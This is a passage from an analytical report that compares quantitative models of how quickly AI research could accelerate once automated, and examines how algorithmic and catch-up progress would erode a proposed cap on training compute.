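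The median r starts from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. It rises to 4 when gains in capability and the improvements developers make after a model's initial training are counted. It then falls to 1.2 because compute for experiments would stop growing, researchers would no longer have ever-larger hardware to design new methods for, and returns probably worsen as software advances. The result is close to the starting value, but several of the adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1.

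The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time, where a doubling is any improvement that helps research as much as twice as many AI copies would. After each one, it updates the time the next will take:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(λα · (1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. The simulation also lowers r by the same amount after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limit of software efficiency and progress stops there.

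Before automation, software in the model doubles every three months and accounts for half of all AI progress, so one year of AI progress equals eight software doublings. With the median inputs, the first doubling after automation takes 11 days (three months divided by 8), and the second takes about 3% less time. Progress stops accelerating when r falls from 1.2 to 1, a sixth of the way to the limit. The median case then continues roughly as follows.

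| Time since full automation | Time per software doubling | Total progress, in years at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 days | 0 |
| 5 months | 9 days | 2 |
| 1 year | 18 days | 4.4 |
| 2 years | 2 months | 5.9 |
| 2.5 years | 3 months | 6.2 |
| 6 years | 14 months | 7 |

After two and a half years, software improves no faster than it did before automation, and after six years it improves much more slowly. Diminishing returns eventually bring something close to a plateau in this model, but by then AI is about seven years of progress beyond the level at which it could replace human researchers.

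This pattern depends on the assumption that r falls steadily, which Davidson and Houlden say could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse while software is still far from the limit, or they might hold up until software has nearly reached it.

Across all the random draws, the simulation gives these chances of compressing several years of AI progress into a short time.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
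|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

They round the one-year figures to 60% and 20% and warn against taking more than one significant figure seriously. For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to reach OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

Allowing for the time it takes to retrain models changes the results by no more than two percentage points. In a version where automation arrives gradually over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, probably because that version also assumes a higher r and more distant limits.

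### How far software efficiency could rise

The distance to the limits of software is the only true ceiling in the simulation. Davidson and Houlden estimate it by comparing AI training with human learning, then asking how much better than human learning a system could be.

They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations and assume that training an AI able to automate AI research would take about 10^28. Training would then be 10,000 times less efficient than human learning, with a range from 100 to a million times. For the second step, they multiply guesses about seven possible improvements.

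| Possible improvement on human learning | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain-sized system | 10 | 100,000 |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 | 10 |
| Better-quality data | 3 | 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 | 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 | 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 | 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 | 10 |
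| All together | about 7,000 | about 10^14 |

The first row has the clearest basis. A brain has about 10^14 connections but, if it takes in one piece of data per second, receives only about 10^9 pieces in 30 years. Developers get the best results from language models with about 20 pieces of text per parameter. By that standard the brain has far too little data for its size, though brains may not follow the same rule.

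They thought the high total was extreme and suspected that some of the improvements overlap, so they reduced it to 10^10. Together, the two steps leave room for a gain of 10^6 to 10^16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate.

These figures describe how much more capable a system could become with the same training compute. Records of past progress mostly measure how much less compute developers need to match an old system. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years, far less than even the low estimate of a millionfold. Even if the low estimate is right, the ceiling is far above human level. The simulation therefore supports an eventual limit to software progress, but gives no reason to expect that limit at human level.

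One reader objected that the paper looked more rigorous than its evidence justified. The reader asked why better data could bring a gain of 300-fold but not 3,000-fold or three-million-fold, since known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. Someone who sees probability distributions and thousands of simulated runs might not realise that several inputs are guesses.

Davidson agreed that the uncertainty about the limits is much wider than the range in the simulation, and he removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecasts. But he defended using a formal model, only four lines of code long, because others can see and change its assumptions. When he raised the upper estimate for improvements on human learning from 10^10 to 10^16, the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of ten years' progress rose by about ten percentage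 points. The objection therefore weakens the forecast of extreme acceleration more than the forecast of moderate acceleration.

### Why better and cheaper AI are both necessary

The simulation treats a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to some number of copies of a less capable one. Tadepalli finds this assumption implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

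His own model divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do. AI's capability rises when it can do a larger share of the tasks, and its efficiency rises when it does more work with the same compute on tasks it can already do. All the tasks are necessary, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another.

Suppose L is the number of human researchers and h is the share of tasks that only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed:

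maximum research output = L · h^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli sets it to 0.61, which makes the exponent about −2.6. Unlimited AI labour then raises output about sixfold if people must do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if they must do a tenth.

The table uses the same formulas to show research output compared with that of the human staff alone.

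| | AI labour equal to 10 times the human staff | AI labour equal to 1,000 times the human staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 50% of tasks | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| AI can do 90% of tasks | 11 | 207 |

A large gain requires both more AI labour and a larger automated share of the work. A hundredfold increase in AI labour achieves little if people still have to do half the work. Raising the automated share to 90% also achieves little if AI labour is scarce, because the same compute has to cover more tasks.

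For progress to accelerate, each doubling of cumulative research must therefore at least double efficiency, which is the condition that r exceeds 1. It must also at least double the maximum output in the formula above, by reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. The lower of these two returns determines whether progress eventually speeds up.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the second return from METR's time horizon for AI tasks. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, which is growth of 1.93 log points a year. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, which corresponds to a factor of 1.31 in the calculation. Research effort grows by 0.86 log points a year, so:

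capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The 0.39 is 1 − σ. This return is well above the threshold, while his efficiency return is only 1.07. But its 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.2, and the calculation assumes that 96 test tasks, mostly in software, represent the work of an AI laboratory.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. Both conditions hold in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% is a share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and he stresses that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Those ranges describe past research, not today's AI development.

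He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter condition, which holds in 80% of draws. The growth of research effort is hard to measure, but it appears in the denominator of both returns, so errors in it don't affect which one is lower. The result depends most on how fast efficiency grows. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

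In the model, people always do some of the tasks, so it can't represent fully automated research, the starting point for Davidson and Houlden. It also counts superhuman skill at a task, such as choosing research directions, only as an efficiency gain.

### A threshold for research productivity

Cunningham and colleagues try to test for an acceleration with data that companies could publish. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

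return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per log unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is r, which they set to 1. From the relation between training compute and ECI scores, they estimate that a rise of one log unit in efficiency, or about 2.7-fold, adds about 6.5 points. Little evidence exists on the middle quantity, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

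1 × gain per point × 6.5 > 1, and therefore gain per point > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

Each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. More recently, Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading this gain over the 16 points gives:

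ln(4) / 16 = 1.39 / 16 ≈ 0.09

That is 9% per point, below the threshold. The same 16 points would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive to reach it.

They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it relies on staff estimates of their own productivity. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. Research output also rises by less than productivity on individual tasks, because human labour is only one input to research.

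Other uncertainties could reverse the conclusion. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the current return would be about 17%, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. It falls from 15% to 8% if r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, and the reported gain of 9% would then exceed it.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger. They do not rule out an acceleration in the near future. The calculation shows what companies would need to measure, but its two percentages are too uncertain to establish whether the feedback is strong enough.

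### Revenue that pays for more research

The three models so far hold compute fixed. In practice, developers use better AI to earn money and attract investment, which they spend on chips and data that improve AI further. Davidson and colleagues include this economic feedback in a model of the whole economy, along with feedback between different kinds of research. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, which speed up software research.

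The feedback loops only have to outweigh diminishing returns together, not individually. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Real growth could not become infinite, but the result shows how little automation outside software is needed in the model to overcome diminishing returns.

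Cunningham and colleagues work out how the strengths of these loops combine. A total of 1 would sustain an acceleration. With the fourfold productivity figure, the loop through AI research has a strength of about 0.56 (0.087 × 6.5), so economic feedback would have to supply the other 0.44. Better AI would have to raise spending on chips and data substantially, and the additional chips and data would have to improve AI substantially in turn. Estimating the strength of this feedback requires five more quantities, and there is little direct evidence for most of them.

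Some of this is clearly happening already at the level of a single company. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still pay for most of their spending. Economic feedback is slower than software feedback because data centres and chips take time to build. It also depends on public consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

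### Scarce compute for experiments

A company with a million automated researchers might not have enough chips for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far additional research labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If it is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips puts an upper limit on research effort, however many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next percentage gain easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers would then produce an explosion.

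They estimated the elasticity from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, the share of research spending that went to compute rose, while the share that went to wages fell. The implications of this shift depend on how one measures compute.

Each unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power as its price fell, they were probably using it in place of labour. On this measure the elasticity is 2.58. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to wages. If companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, they probably could not do without them. On this measure the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable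 from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all.

The data can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate suggesting that OpenAI spent far more of its compute on experiments than on the final training of released models.

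A low elasticity of substitution between labour and compute would lower the results of all four models. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, at which scarce compute slows research but sets no upper limit on it. If the elasticity were 0.5 instead, and labour and compute were initially equally important, unlimited labour could at most double research effort. With their λ of 0.6, progress would then be at most 1.5 times as fast, which is below the lowest initial speed-up in their range.

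Some evidence suggests that compute constrains progress less than this. In a survey that Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, whereas an elasticity of 0.5 implies 64%. However, the researchers had not experienced such conditions, and copies of an AI might use compute differently.

Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of his model, though he calls the need for it one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite this need as one reason why each additional ECI point might eventually add less to research productivity. In the economic model of Davidson and colleagues, higher revenue can pay for more experiments, which partly eases the constraint, although the chips take time to arrive.

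Even an absolute shortage of compute would only hold research effort roughly constant, so A would keep rising at a falling percentage rate.

### Acceleration observed so far

AI companies report large changes in how their staff work. According to Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. These results are consistent with faster research, but lines of code only measure activity, and good individual decisions may not shorten a project that is waiting for a training run.

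In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February. The estimate covers 378 kinds of task weighted by staff time, though Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Claude still works under human supervision on the tasks it leads. If those tasks were fully automated and AI gave no help with the rest, Tadepalli's formula would allow research output to rise at most 2.2-fold, however much AI labour was available. The rapid growth in Claude's share of the work is therefore compatible with a modest increase in the pace of research.

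METR's time horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, but about every 131 days from 2023 onwards. AI research assistants are unlikely to explain much of this speed-up, because it began before they were very useful. Whitfill and Wu think it is safe to assume that AI contributed no research labour up to 2023, and they treat 2024 as borderline. Tadepalli also uses an estimate that growing compute accounts for about half of the increase in the time horizon, so the faster trend does not show that software progress alone can sustain an acceleration.

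## How far algorithmic progress weakens a cap on training compute

If growing compute accounts for about half of the rise in time horizons, a cap on training compute would remove only that half. Developers would have to keep every training run below a fixed number of operations, but they could keep finding ways to get more out of each operation.

With training compute fixed, effective compute grows exactly as fast as algorithmic efficiency, A. If A triples every year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3^5 = 243 in five years. Under the limit of 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues propose, a developer could then match a run that would have taken about 2.4 × 10^26 operations when the cap began. A model like DeepSeek-R1, which took four times the limit, could be trained within the limit after 15 months. If A only doubles every year, effective compute grows by a factor of 32 in five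 years, and at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it grows by a factor of 100,000.

### If research effort stops growing

When discoveries get harder to make, A can keep tripling only if research effort keeps growing. Suppose instead that effort freezes at today's level when the cap begins. The idea production function then becomes:

(dA/dt) / A = g · A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of A at the start, when A is 1. The solution has the same form as the one for AI researchers with r below 1, but with β in place of β − λ. After t years:

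A = (1 + β · g · t)^(1/β)

λ doesn't appear because it only describes the effect of changes in effort. Let λ and β both be 0.6, so that r is 1, and let A start at a growth rate that would triple it in a year, which makes g about 1.1. After five years, the expression in brackets is 4.3, and A is 4.3^(1/0.6), or about 11.

Diminishing returns reduce the five-year gain in A from 243-fold to 11-fold, so the cap still weakens, but far more slowly. A permitted run is worth 100 times as much after about four years if A triples every year, but only after more than 22 years if research effort is frozen. With frozen effort, most of the loosening comes early, and A rises only 2.6-fold in the second five years.

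The next table shows how much depends on β. Every row starts from the same growth rate.

| β | Where this value comes from | Rise in A after five years | Rise in A after ten years | Annual growth of A after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No fishing-out | 243-fold | 59,000-fold | 200% |
| 0.2 | Computer chips | 41-fold | 330-fold | 69% |
| 0.6 | Example above | 11-fold | 29-fold | 29% |
| 1 | Illustration | 6.5-fold | 12-fold | 18% |
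| 3.4 | US economy | 2.4-fold | 2.9-fold | 6% |
| 7.2 | Corn seed | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold | 3% |

Estimates of r for AI measure only the ratio of λ to β, so they can't show which row applies. An r of 1 is consistent with λ and β both being 0.2, which gives a 41-fold gain in five years, and with both being 1, which gives a 6.5-fold gain. Uncertainty about duplicated work therefore makes it uncertain how long a compute cap would last.

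A cap on training compute would not by itself freeze research effort. A company that can't train larger models could still hire researchers and use its spare chips for experiments or to run AI researchers. If AI supplies the effort, so that effort grows in proportion to A, then in the example with λ and β at 0.6, A keeps tripling every year and the five-year gain is again 243-fold. The slower figures apply only if something else holds research back, such as a separate limit on research.

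### Gains that depend on the size of the training run

These calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to find out which changes had made language models more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, by a factor of 22,000 according to one well-known estimate.

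The researchers began with a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version, such as the way the model keeps track of word order or the procedure that adjusts it during training. They then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components changed the compute needed by less than twofold. All the improvements together, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM to transformers, reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times less than 22,000-fold.

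Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. On their fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

They then extended the curves to the size of 2023 training runs, about 10^22 operations. At that size, replacing LSTMs with early transformers multiplies training efficiency by 352, and correcting the balance between model size and training text multiplies it by another 3.7. Everything else they counted adds a combined factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, down from 6,930-fold in an earlier version of the paper. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on the size of the training run, account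 for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

Measured progress can therefore continue for years without a new discovery. If developers train the same modern type of transformer on ever more compute, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as a plainer transformer trained on the same compute. A cap would stop the apparent growth, because that growth comes from larger runs.

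Cunningham and colleagues summarise these results as progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. Over five years, those rates compound to 7.6-fold and 98-fold. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise attributes most progress in the leading models to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a 7.5-fold gain. It also finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability. If the most efficient developer's methods leaked, some rivals could therefore do much more under a cap without any new discoveries.

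A limit of 10^24 operations is also far above the small scale in these experiments. It would stop the advantage of existing methods from growing, but a new design would bring its full advantage at 10^24 operations as soon as developers adopted it. If another change were worth as much as the switch from LSTMs to transformers was at 10^22, it would loosen the cap more than five years of tripling would. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that such changes are rare and that small refinements fill the years between them. A cap might therefore hold well for years and then lose much of its effect within months.

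### How a compute cap could cause a real stall

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme form of scale dependence. With training compute written as T, the usual assumption is that capability equals A · T. They replace it with:

capability = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms help only while A is below T. If a cap holds T at 100, for example, they stop helping once A reaches 100.

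| A | Capability if it equals A · T | Capability if it equals min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Once A reaches 100, capability stays at T², or 10,000, regardless of further research. The idea production function never produces such a ceiling. A cap on compute alone would then create a lasting plateau, even if millions of AI researchers kept improving A.

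Under the same formula, breaches are more dangerous than in the usual model. If A has reached 1,000 when someone trains a model with twice the permitted compute, capability rises fourfold. With ten times the permitted compute, it rises a hundredfold, compared with tenfold in the usual model. Researchers would have built up a stock of methods that become useful only when the cap fails.

Cunningham and colleagues use this model to illustrate a possibility and don't claim that it describes AI. They also suggest another explanation for the findings about scale, which is that developers may have found methods that work best in large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. Under a long-term cap, developers would have reason to look for methods that suit the permitted size, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

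The NanoGPT speedrun supports this explanation. Its contestants made training more than 20 times as fast without extra chips. Some of that gain came from using the chips more fully, which would not weaken a cap on the number of operations. The contest still shows that people can make fast progress on a small budget when they aim for it.

Another comparison holds compute nearly constant. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but scores much higher on the academic exam MMLU. That implies algorithmic progress of about two- to fivefold a year. If OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b partly on the output of a larger model, a technique called distillation, then this estimate is too high for a world with a cap, because there would be no new larger models to distill from.

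Better data is another source of progress that may not need larger training runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and training datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs and found that better data contributed more than better designs. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It finds this easier to explain by better data than by methods that depend on scale.

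The size of the scale effect is uncertain too. Epoch AI points out that the largest experiments used 10^18 operations, and the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17, so the results for leading models rely on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total gain falls to 485-fold if the difference in slope between the two curves is 25% smaller, and rises to 35,860-fold if it is 25% larger.

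A cap could also slow the discovery of new algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post by researchers at the University of Chicago, reports that the most valuable past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. This is a strong reason to expect few discoveries that would help only above the cap. The finding matters less for methods that work below the cap, because researchers could still test those at full size. Overall, the evidence suggests that a compute cap would slow algorithmic progress by more than the simple formula implies, but it gives little reason to expect progress to stop completely.

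### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much slower compute growth would delay progress on METR's time horizon. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that A follows the idea production function with experimental compute as the only research input. More or better researchers, human or AI, have no effect in this model, so it rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption.

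If compute for training and experiments grows at the same steady rate, A grows r times as fast, and therefore:

growth of time horizon = η · (1 + r) · growth of compute

Here η (eta) measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. The time horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly steady rates up to 2025, which implies that η was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

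To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family share their training methods but differ in size, so any difference in time horizon should come from compute. The relationship between compute and time horizon was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, though it flattened slightly for the largest models. They estimate η at about 0.45, so each doubling of effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%.

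The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in the press. Under those projections, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029, and at an 80% success rate seven years later than the trend implies. A one-week horizon at 50% would be delayed by only two years, because AI would make more of the necessary progress before the slowdown. If the flattening among the largest models is real, that delay would grow from two years to seven.

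The assumption about researchers changes the result only slightly, as long as the researchers are human. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff to the model, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But they say the forecast holds only until AI systems that do research can drive progress without more compute. METR's more recent data also show faster growth since 2023 than before, which makes the steady trend behind the forecast less certain.

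The forecast describes a slowdown in which compute keeps growing. If compute stopped growing, the formula implies that the time horizon would eventually stop growing too, but growth in A would take many years to slow down. Combining the forecast's value of η with the earlier arithmetic gives an estimate of what would happen in the meantime.

| Case | Rise in effective compute over five years | Rise in time horizon over five years |
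|---|---|---|
| Training compute capped, research effort frozen (β = 0.6) | 11-fold | 3-fold |
| Training compute capped, A triples every year | 243-fold | 12-fold |
| Time horizon doubles every seven months, as in 2019–2025 | — | 380-fold |

On this measure, a compute cap slows progress a great deal even if A keeps tripling. If AI could do a day's work when the cap began, it could do about 12 days' work five years later, compared with more than a year's work without the cap. But if the aim is to keep AI at human level, even a twelvefold increase may be too much.

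### Catching up with the capped level

Even if the best permitted system hardly improves, the compute needed to match it can fall quickly. This fall in the compute needed to reach an existing capability is called catch-up progress. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know that the goal is possible and can use the leader's model to produce training data, a method called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its predecessor, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation doesn't by itself get a developer beyond the best existing model.

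The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The paper covers models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the team identified every model that had reached the score with less compute than any earlier one, then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward scores with better data was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the team guessed 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

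As a check, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year.

The results for individual scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest arose partly because xAI's Grok 3, the first model to reach one of the scores, used more compute than it needed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that a method whose results vary so widely is unreliable. When the team left out Grok 3 and another model he had singled out, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah then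 withdrew his claim that those two models explained the result.

Shah's other objections help explain why earlier estimates are lower. Developers increasingly train models to do well on popular tests, which exaggerates progress. Reasoning models also reach high scores with less training compute partly because they use more compute when they answer, which the estimate doesn't count. Shah nevertheless agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress. He forecast that the compute needed to reach one DeepSeek model's score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, not far from MIRI's 20-fold.

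The familiar threefold figure leaves out reasoning models and other gains from later training. A 2025 analysis by Ho and colleagues found sixfold progress a year, using a statistical model that excluded distilled AI models. When they compared AI models directly, much as MIRI did, the median was about tenfold. Including distilled models changed their main result little, so distillation may explain less of the gap than expected.

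The draft agreement limits training to 10^24 operations and requires no monitoring below 10^22. The table shows how long it would take, at each rate of algorithmic progress, for a capability that first needed 10^24 operations to need only 10^22.

| Fall in the compute requirement each year | Basis | Time until 10^22 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 11 years |
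| 2.5-fold | Cost of matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 5 years |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 4 years |
| 10-fold | Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | 2 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 20 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 14 months |

The fastest rates may not last, because they come from two years in which developers adopted distillation and reasoning training, and each may bring much of its gain only once. But even at the pretraining rate, the compute needed to reach the capped capability would fall below the monitored range well within a decade.

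Catch-up progress matters even sooner if a government sets the cap below the best existing systems, as the draft agreement does. Developers who keep to the limit can then use those existing systems to train their own models as they catch up. With catch-up progress of 16-fold a year, it could take them six months to match a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations and 20 months to match one trained with 10^26.

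### A threshold that falls over time

To keep capability constant, regulators would have to lower the compute threshold as fast as the compute requirement falls. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a limit of 10^24 operations must fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years, which is below the level where monitoring now begins. With research effort frozen and β at 0.6, the limit would only need to fall to about 9 × 10^22. Regulators might be able to lower it more slowly if algorithmic gains depend strongly on scale, because smaller runs would then benefit less from the best methods. In the extreme model of Cunningham and colleagues, once A exceeds T, halving the permitted compute cuts capability to a quarter.

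Estimates of algorithmic progress run from 1.5-fold to 60-fold a year, so nobody could set a reliable schedule in advance for lowering the compute threshold. Regulators would need to keep measuring how little compute a given capability takes, and each reduction in the threshold would bring more people and more ordinary computers under the rules. Models released before a reduction would also stay in circulation.

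## Whether limits on research could keep AI near human level

Regulators would have to lower a compute threshold less often if they could also slow the research that makes training more efficient. Slowing this research becomes much harder once AI reaches human level, because the AI systems allowed under the cap can do the research themselves, and anyone with enough chips can run many copies of them.

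### Researchers that arrive with the cap

Suppose λ and β are both 0.6, A is tripling every year, and copies of a human-level system then raise research effort a hundredfold. Progress at first becomes about 16 times as fast (100^0.6). Even if the copies never improve, A nearly triples in the first month and rises 58-fold in the first year, which is nearly four years of progress at the earlier rate. In the second year A only triples again, because the copies have already found the easier improvements. Regulators who waited for the systems to arrive before writing rules would therefore miss the period of fastest progress.

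Developers who want to study alignment would use the copies, so whether the cap holds depends on what the copies work on. The table shows what happens if some of this hundredfold workforce does capabilities research (research that makes AI more capable).

| Share of copies on capabilities research | Effort compared with before the cap | Initial pace of progress | Rise in A after one year | Rise in A after five years |
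|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 times | 16 times | 58-fold | 750-fold |
| 10% | 10 times | 4 times | 8.5-fold | 80-fold |
| 1% | the same | the same | 2.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 0.1% | a tenth | a quarter | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold |

If 99% of the copies work on alignment, the remaining 1% can still improve capabilities as fast as the whole field did before the cap. To cut the pace to a quarter of that, developers would have to limit capabilities research to one copy in a thousand.

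Alignment research and capabilities research overlap. Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, argues that research that advances both usually does more harm than good. A reader replied that several leading alignment methods, such as training models on human feedback, also make models more capable when they work well. An inspector would have to decide whether to allow such projects, and a developer could try to evade the cap by describing capabilities research as alignment research.

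A rule that fixed the number of AI copies would still let research effort grow as the copies improved. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that each AI researcher can become more intelligent, and can develop better judgement about which research to pursue much faster than people can.

Scarce computing power for experiments would make the cap easier to maintain. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and compute stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress only 4 times as fast. A then rises 8.5-fold in the first year instead of 58-fold. That is still about two years of progress at the earlier rate, but the slower rise gives regulators more time to react.

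### Small and secret teams

When λ is below 1, removing researchers slows progress less than proportionally. If a ban cuts research effort by 90% and λ is 0.6, progress continues at about 25% of its earlier pace, and A rises 2.7-fold over five years. After the same cut, the pace would be 10% of its earlier level if λ were 1 and 63% if λ were 0.2, and A would rise 1.6-fold and 6.5-fold respectively over the five years.

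A low λ makes a cap less vulnerable to a surge in the number of AI researchers, but it also makes a ban on research less effective. With λ at 0.2, a hundredfold increase in AI researchers makes progress only 2.5 times as fast, but a ban on most research does little to slow progress. With λ at 1, a ban works well as long as nobody gets around it by running many copies of AI researchers.

The formula probably exaggerates how much a very small field could do. In the earlier example of researchers choosing at random among 100 ideas, cutting the number of researchers from a thousand to a hundred loses just over a third of the ideas tested. Cutting it again to ten loses most of the rest, because there is little duplication left to remove. Secret teams also can't read one another's results, so they repeat work that an open field would share. A strict ban might therefore work much better than a moderate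 one.

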